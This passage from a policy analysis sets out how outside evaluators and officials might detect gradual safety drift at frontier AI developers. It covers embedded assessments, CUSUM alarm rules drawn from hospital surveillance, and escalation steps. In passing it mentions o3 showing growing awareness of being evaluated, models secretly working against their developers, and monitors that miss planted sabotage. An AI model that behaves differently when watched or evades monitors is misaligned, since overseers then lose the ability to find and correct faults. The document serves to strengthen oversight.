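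Before an embedded assessment begins, the developer and evaluator have to agree on what to examine, how to gather information, how long to stay, when to visit, what terms apply, what to publish and whom to tell about serious problems.

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to examine at least monitoring, permissions and alignment. For monitoring, evaluators would check whether the system covers the agents' important actions and whether anyone responds to its warnings. For permissions, they would check what agents can reach and how staff approve each increase in access. This check would have helped Larch most, but nobody seems to have tried it by the time the paper appeared. For alignment, evaluators would test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, including during training.

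Access during training matters because some changes happen before there is a finished model to test. While OpenAI was training o3 to be more capable, the rate at which the model's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20%. An evaluator who tested only the final version would have missed the rise. Other bad behaviour can appear during training and then stop being visible, even if the model hasn't lost it.

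What evaluators check can matter more than how much they can access. An evaluator who read 1,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 cybersecurity test runs at random would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six affected runs (1 − (1 − 6/141,006)^1000). By checking whether the test environment could reach the internet, the evaluator might have found the mistake in a day.

Evaluators can gather information from the company's systems, staff and documents, and will usually need all three. Larch might state in its documents that a person approves every training run, while its system logs contain no approvals since April. An engineer could then explain why. Staff may talk less freely when an evaluator is present, or move sensitive discussions elsewhere.

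The terms should give evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work, protect them from lawsuits over good-faith testing, and require them to disclose conflicts of interest. If the developer refuses a request for more information, it should explain why.

Public disclosure can range from nothing to a detailed report. The paper recommends detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information from them but couldn't remove findings just because they are embarrassing. Some developers might join only if they could block publication completely, in which case the public might learn that an assessment took place but not what it found.

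Evaluators would first take serious problems to a senior employee responsible for safety. If that person didn't resolve the problem, the evaluators could take it to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government.

### What each schedule would miss

Suppose evaluators had been examining Larch when it removed human approval for training runs on 5 April 2027. Under the table's assumptions, they would have found the change whenever they looked at the permission records.

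| Schedule | When they would find the change | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous, with weekly checks of permissions | By 12 April | Changes buried in too much material, or ones they have grown used to |
| Periodic, at the end of each quarter | 30 June | Temporary changes, or practices that Larch tidies up before the visit |
| Event-based | Soon after Larch reports the change, or never if it doesn't | Small steps that never count as an event |
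| Unannounced, on one random day each quarter | After about 48 days on average | Changes that begin and end between visits |

Random visits do better than quarterly ones here because Larch made the change early in the quarter. If the change were equally likely on any day of a 90-day quarter, an end-of-quarter visit would find it after 45 days on average and a random visit after 52.5 days. The advantage of random visits is that Larch couldn't prepare for them. If Larch granted a permission for 30 days and removed it before the scheduled visit, a random visit would have a one-in-three chance of falling within those 30 days.

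Event-based visits have the same weakness as the laws on material changes, because the developer usually has to notice the event and report it. They work better for serious incidents than for gradual change. Visits at the developer's discretion may be worse, since a company might invite evaluators only when it expects a good result.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with targeted investigations after incidents or major changes. Until evaluators have enough staff, they would accept regular visits, with extra ones when something important happens. The comparison above supports preferring continuous assessment for gradual change, provided that the permanent team has time to look at the right records.

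### Audits and reviews of documents

Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. If a change is equally likely on any day, the next annual audit will come about six months later on average. Audits could still reveal a trend if auditors repeated the same checks every year. Unlike an auditor who checks only compliance, an evaluator can also test whether Larch's rules work.

Evaluators can also review a developer's documents without working inside the company. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it published an original review and an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. An outside reviewer can therefore improve a report, but will find it harder to notice what the company left out.

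### Invited evaluators and officials

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and negotiate the terms. Officials with legal powers don't need an invitation and can order a company to fix what they find, but they may understand the systems less well. As a compromise, officials could choose the evaluators. The AI Act already lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model.

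Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories, according to *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026). The teams would probably need the developers' consent or a new law, because the Commission's existing powers cover information requests and evaluations more clearly than a permanent presence. Much of the relevant work also happens outside the EU.

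Martino Lena argues that access won't be enough while developers define the terms of their own safety claims. In tests of what GPT-6 Astra could do, for example, OpenAI counted refusals as successes. That choice is cautious, because it avoids underestimating a model that could do the task but declined. But a developer that later counted refusals as failures could report a lower score for an unchanged model. She wants the AI Office to keep a public list of the points where developers make such judgements, so that officials can compare them across companies and over time.

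Evaluators who depend on a company's invitation can also lose access. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving the UK AI Security Institute access beforehand, days before Anthropic's chief executive promised to host embedded evaluators. Adding a private evaluator may not increase scrutiny if a public one loses access.

### Do the objections defeat the idea?

Capture seems the hardest objection to answer, because spending years with one company makes it more likely. Wills's longer article suggests rotating supervisors at least every five years, making them wait before they join a company they supervised, and giving someone the job of arguing against the team's conclusions. The drawback of rotation is that a new team has to learn how the company works. Having colleagues outside the company review the findings would preserve more of that knowledge than rotation would.

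The risk to trade secrets is easier to manage. Evaluators may overhear things unrelated to their work, but developers can give them company laptops, restrict copying and limit which rivals they may join afterwards. These limits could make an evaluator less likely to take secrets to a competitor than an employee who is free to move there. On-site work can also be safer than remote access over the internet, and keeping the most sensitive material at the company would leave fewer government copies for hackers to steal.

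Legal risk could discourage developers from volunteering for assessments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November and described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. Charnock and colleagues point to a court order that made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a security breach. An honest assessment might therefore help someone sue the company that allowed it, while a company that refused would have no such report. Requiring assessments at every large developer would remove that advantage.

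The cost to developers is probably modest compared with that of a serious incident, but evaluators have less capacity to spare. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory. Anthropic's figures for August support him. If six people each read 50 flagged transcripts a day, they would get through 1,500 in a five-day week, out of roughly 100,000, so they would have to choose their subjects carefully.

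Arbitrary discretion is a danger only if the inspectors or evaluators can give companies orders. Wills proposes limiting supervisors to the most serious risks and letting them begin with informal advice. That would reduce the danger, but companies would still face some uncertainty.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI had in place

Anthropic announced its first partner, Accenture, on 18 September 2026, six days after its chief executive's promise. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. It also says that there are no standards for access or reporting and no settled way to fund independent evaluators. A partnership of that size could make it harder to persuade outsiders that Accenture is independent.

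In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the team's six members have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing the redacted information.

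METR was the only evaluator with this level of access. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio, for example, was reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needed Anthropic's permission to publish. *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* (UA.News, relaying TechCrunch) reports that Anthropic encouraged staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

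OpenAI's programme was narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its pilot assessors. ITPro describes their tasks:

- Apollo studies whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- Goodfire analyses models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
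- METR assesses alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
- Transluce looks for gaps in the company's alignment tests.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

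Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the programme didn't meet Altman's promise. The programme's limits matter for detecting gradual change, because an engineer might mention on Slack that nobody approves training runs any more but not think it worth reporting. Anthropic's arrangement seems more likely to catch such a remark.

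Neither arrangement guarantees that an oversight body would learn of a change quickly. If evaluators at Larch found the new permission on 12 April but published only at the end of the quarter, officials would read about it on 30 June, the same day California could expect Larch's summary. The evaluators could report the change even if Larch considered it unimportant, but for officials to learn of it sooner, the evaluators would also need permission to tell them before publishing.

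## How can a real shift be told from noise, and what should an alarm lead to?

Evaluators who found the new permission at Larch wouldn't need statistics to show that something had changed, because an agent either can start training runs without approval or can't. Most indicators are harder to read because they vary by chance. Suppose testers plant 100 sabotage attempts a week, and Larch's monitor misses 10 one week and 14 the next. If its true miss rate is 10%, the weekly count typically varies by about three either way (√(100 × 0.1 × 0.9)), so 14 misses are only weak evidence that the monitor has got worse.

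Factories have used control charts for this problem since the 1920s. These charts compare each new reading with a baseline average and a standard deviation, which measures how far readings usually are from the average. For Larch's monitor, the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 3.

### Two alarm rules

The simplest rule, known to statisticians as the three-sigma rule, raises an alarm when one reading lies more than three standard deviations from the baseline. Larch's monitor would have to miss at least 20 attempts in a single week to trigger an alarm. The rule works well for sudden failures, but it doesn't use earlier readings. If the monitor missed 14 attempts every week for a year, the rule would never raise an alarm.

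The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small departures. Each reading first becomes *y*, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the baseline. The running total *C* then changes as follows:

new *C* = max(0, old *C* + *y* − *k*)

An alarm sounds when *C* passes a limit, *h*, which is commonly set at 5. The allowance *k* is usually half the shift the user wants to catch, so *k* = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation. At 14 misses a week, *y* is 1.33 and *C* grows by 0.83 a week, so it passes 5 in the seventh week. A second total detects falls in the same way.

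The total can't fall below zero. *Debate*, an article on monitoring surgeons, explains that without this floor, a long run of good results would push the total well below zero and hide a later decline.

Real readings are less regular. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, uses simulated readings with a baseline of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. After the seventh reading, the true average rises by about 1.3 standard deviations.

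| Reading | Value | *y* | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91: alarm |

The CUSUM raises an alarm five readings after the shift. The three-sigma rule never raises one, because none of the fifteen readings in the example reaches 65. The highest reading, 60.7, is the fourth, before the shift, so an official who looked only for peaks would have picked the wrong moment.

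### How long detection takes

The textbook gives the average number of readings each rule needs. The last two columns below convert the CUSUM figures into time.

| Size of shift, in standard deviations | Three-sigma rule | CUSUM | CUSUM, quarterly readings | CUSUM, weekly readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 9.5 years | 38 weeks |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 2.6 years | 10 weeks |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 1 year | 4 weeks |
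| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 8 months | 3 weeks |

The three-sigma rule would take 11 years of quarterly reports to detect a shift of one standard deviation. It detects very large shifts slightly faster than the CUSUM, so many users run both.

The comparison between quarterly and weekly data assumes every reading is equally noisy. That is reasonable if each quarterly figure comes from one test run or one week's logs. But if Larch reports an average over all 13 weeks, much of the noise cancels out, and a shift of one weekly standard deviation equals about 3.6 (√13) standard deviations of the quarterly average. The three-sigma rule would then catch the shift in about 1.4 quarters, or 18 weeks. Weekly data would still reveal it sooner, but by weeks instead of years. An oversight body that can't get weekly figures should at least ask for averages over the whole quarter.

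### The price of false alarms

Suppose an oversight body tracks 20 indicators at each of eight developers and gets a reading of each one every quarter, or 640 readings a year. If it investigates every reading that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time, it can expect about 32 false alarms a year even if nothing changes. If it also detects two real shifts, only about one alarm in 17 will be real.

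The three-sigma rule gives a false alarm about once in 370 readings and the CUSUM about once in 465, so either would produce fewer than two false alarms a year. Weekly reporting would let officials detect changes sooner, but it would raise the number of readings to 8,320 a year. The CUSUM would then produce about 18 false alarms a year, leading to more wasted inquiries.

### What happened in health care

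English health regulators have faced this problem on a far larger scale. Two scandals prompted much of the interest in it. Harold Shipman, a family doctor, killed more than 200 of his patients between 1975 and 1998 and was finally caught because of a badly forged will. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, too many babies died after heart surgery.

In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (2003), Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues applied a close relative of the CUSUM to old records from the Bristol and Shipman cases. The test could have raised an alarm about Bristol once a national register of heart surgery for 1991 came out. For Shipman, the alarm could have come in 1985 or not until 1997, depending on the source of the data and whom the researchers compared him with. In both cases, the researchers already knew whom to examine.

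A regulator would have had to pick Shipman out from thousands of other doctors. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes a pilot in which many doctors had apparently high death rates for innocent reasons, such as looking after elderly people in care homes.

In 2007 the regulator began following up alerts about hospital deaths. Its system could scan around 200,000 CUSUMs at a time, covering about 1,200 groups of patients at 160 hospital trusts, the organisations that run English public hospitals. The regulator set the threshold near a probability of one in 1,000, after finding that this usually kept false alarms below 10% of all alarms. The system produced about 30 alerts a quarter.

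The best-known success was Mid Staffordshire, a trust that had set off alerts for several conditions since mid-2007. The trust repeatedly blamed the way it coded its records, and officials spent months hearing this explanation, which turned out to be wrong. The regulator opened an investigation in March 2008 and found sustained excess deaths and many organisational failures.

*National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) audited a parallel system run by Imperial College London. The system generated 860 alerts between 2007 and 2016. Letters went to hospitals a median of 15 weeks after the threshold was crossed, and the regulator's cases then stayed open for a median of 23 weeks. The regulator pursued 154 of a sample of 204 alerts. The hospitals' own reviews found care they could improve in 69% of those 154 cases and coding problems in half. In a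 quarter, the hospital thought poor care might have affected patients.

The 69% probably makes the system look better than it was, because reviewers who know that an alarm has sounded will look harder for faults. Nobody reviewed comparable cases at hospitals without alerts, so the audit can't show how much poor care the system missed. Cecil and her co-authors acknowledge that the high threshold limits the system's sensitivity, and that a hospital without an alert may still have problems.

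Some alerts were also due to chance. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Bottle and colleagues, 2018) estimates up to 17 false alarms a year by multiplying about 135 hospital trusts by 122 conditions and procedures and a 0.1% yearly error rate. False alarms could account for 19% of the alerts from 2011 to 2013.

The same study shows how easily a regulator could take credit for an improvement it didn't cause. The relative risk of death rose by about 5% a month in the year before an alert and fell by 61% in the nine months after it. But much of the fall seems to have come straight away, before the letters reached hospitals about three months later. Some hospitals may have spotted the problem themselves, and others may have had a run of bad luck that ended. Similarly, if Larch's figures improve after an official asks about them, the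 question may not be the cause.

*Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* compared a sequential test with Massachusetts' official reports on heart-bypass deaths. The test flagged six of 83 hospital-years, and the state flagged five. The state's list was also a statistical judgement, so the similar totals don't prove that either method found the worst care.

### Why AI data fit badly

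Analysts in England can compare a hospital with more than a hundred others and adjust for its patients' ages and illnesses. There are perhaps eight frontier AI developers, too few to establish how much companies normally differ. Adjusting for how many tasks agents do and how dangerous those tasks are would also require data that most developers don't publish.

Baselines are a bigger problem. The textbook's standard advice is to estimate the average and standard deviation from 25 groups of four or five measurements. At one reading a quarter, collecting even 100 measurements would take 25 years. With less data, the limits can easily be too narrow, which causes more false alarms, or too wide, which slows detection. A short baseline can also be unfair. Spiegelhalter and colleagues report that Taunton and Somerset, an English NHS trust, had 37 cases of a hospital infection one year and 23 the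 next. The government happened to use the second year as the baseline for its reduction targets. The trust then had about 40 cases in each of the next three years and missed its target every time.

Many AI indicators have no stable level. The number of unapproved commands at Larch grew by 15% a quarter, so a CUSUM on it would soon raise an alarm and keep raising it. Officials could instead chart departures from the expected growth, but then growth at the expected rate would never raise an alarm, however large the number became.

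The hospital regulators' methods suggest a better option. They include three CUSUMs, which compare a hospital with its own past, with the average hospital, and with a level that is only just tolerable. The last comparison seems the most useful for AI because it doesn't require a stable past or many similar companies, but someone other than the developer has to decide what is tolerable.

A change in an indicator's definition can look like a change in risk, as with the code figures from Anthropic and Google. Hospitals have this problem even with deaths, which are much easier to define than "work led by AI". When a developer changes a definition, it should report figures under both the old and new definitions for several periods. Otherwise officials have to start a new baseline, and a developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could redefine its indicators every year.

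Self-reporting is probably the hardest problem to solve statistically. Suppose Larch's true miss rate rises by one standard deviation, but the company classifies borderline cases generously and reports only half that rise. The CUSUM's average delay in raising an alarm would grow from about 10 readings to 38, and no single report would look false. Officials would need to check a sample of the logs themselves or send evaluators to do it.

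For now, formal alarms seem best suited to data that developers collect daily or weekly, such as the results of planted sabotage attempts. A developer's own staff or embedded evaluators could run these alarms. Officials with only a few quarterly figures would do better to plot them, compare them with a fixed limit and ask about anything odd.

### From a question to a restriction

An alarm shows that chance is an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't identify the cause. The English regulator therefore first checked whether an alarm came from the way a hospital recorded its data or from an unusual mix of patients. If neither explained it, the regulator asked the hospital for information. Many hospitals then agreed a plan of improvements, and full investigations were rare.

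The right threshold for an alarm depends on what the alarm leads to. An office could cope with 32 false alarms a year if each led only to an email. If each led to a model's suspension, some developer would have to stop work without cause about every 11 days. Officials can therefore ask questions on weak evidence, but they should usually require much stronger evidence before they restrict anything.

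The possible harm matters too. Suppose that suspending Larch's agent for a week costs $5 million, and that leaving a faulty monitor in place for that week would cause $500 million of damage on average. Suspension is then worthwhile if the chance of a real fault is above 1%, so waiting for near-certainty would be a mistake.

A scheme for Larch's monitor might have five steps. The thresholds and deadlines here are only illustrations.

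| Step | What sets it off | What officials do | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data check | The CUSUM passes 3 | Look for a change in definitions, test design or number of tasks | One week |
| Question | The data check doesn't explain the rise | Ask Larch what changed and request the logs | Two weeks |
| Targeted test | The CUSUM passes 5, or Larch's answer is inadequate | Send evaluators to plant new sabotage attempts | 30 days |
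| Narrow restriction | The test confirms a fault | Require human approval for the kinds of command the monitor misses | Until Larch passes a new test |
| Wider restriction | The fault continues or spreads | Suspend the agent or the model | Monthly review |

If the monitor missed 14 attempts every week, the data check would begin in week 4 and the test in week 7 at the latest. If it suddenly missed 60, officials should go straight to a restriction. Only the European Commission could order the last two steps, and perhaps not for a purely internal agent.

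Once Larch said it had fixed the fault, officials could restart the CUSUM at 2.5 instead of zero. According to the textbook, the CUSUM then detects a shift of one standard deviation after an average of 6.4 readings instead of 10.4, with only slightly more false alarms. This head start is suitable when officials already have some reason to doubt the repair.

Some risks need action even when there is no alarm. *Shewhart's Forgotten Lessons*, a Lancet paper that covers both Bristol and Shipman, distinguishes ordinary variation within a process from variation with a special cause. If Larch's monitor has always missed 10% of attempts, a control chart will show nothing unusual. If 10% is too many, Larch needs a better monitor, and asking what went wrong in a particular week won't help.

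### Fixed rules or judgement?

The main reason to fix responses in advance is that officials find it easy to wait. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors kept gathering evidence, and the Mid Staffordshire hospital trust kept blaming its data coding. Mehta proposes that groups of officials and outside experts agree before an incident on immediate measures, such as isolating a network or revoking access, so that everyone knows who must respond.

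This argument is stronger when AI acts quickly. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) contends that reviewing conduct afterwards becomes an ineffective way to manage risk when AI acts autonomously. The paper is mainly about businesses that use AI, but its point seems at least as strong for developers whose agents run for days.

The case for judgement is that a fixed rule can be wrong in ways its designers didn't foresee. A change in test design could push the CUSUM past 5 and trigger a needless restriction. Developers may also manage their figures to stay just below a known threshold. Mehta warns that a sudden, severe penalty at one threshold could lead companies to hide progress or race to cross the threshold before the rules tighten, and prefers gradual, predictable steps. A dangerous result on a test agreed in advance could still trigger tighter controls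 at once.

With the Capability Surge Index, officials must respond publicly but keep the final decision, a compromise Mehta calls "guided discretion". The same approach could work for a single developer if the early steps were automatic but the restrictions were not. Once the CUSUM passed 3, an official would have to check the data and send any questions on time. After a failed test, a narrow restriction would apply unless officials gave written reasons for waiving it.

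The English records show why those reasons matter. In 62% of the 204 cases in the audit, Cecil and colleagues found no information on why the regulator had or hadn't pursued the alert. The regulator pursued only 44% of alerts from hospitals that had set off one for the same condition in the previous year, compared with 79% of other alerts. Some of the repeat alerts may have overlapped with inquiries already under way. But when an indicator keeps rising, a second alarm should normally move the case up a step, and an official who decides otherwise should have to explain why.
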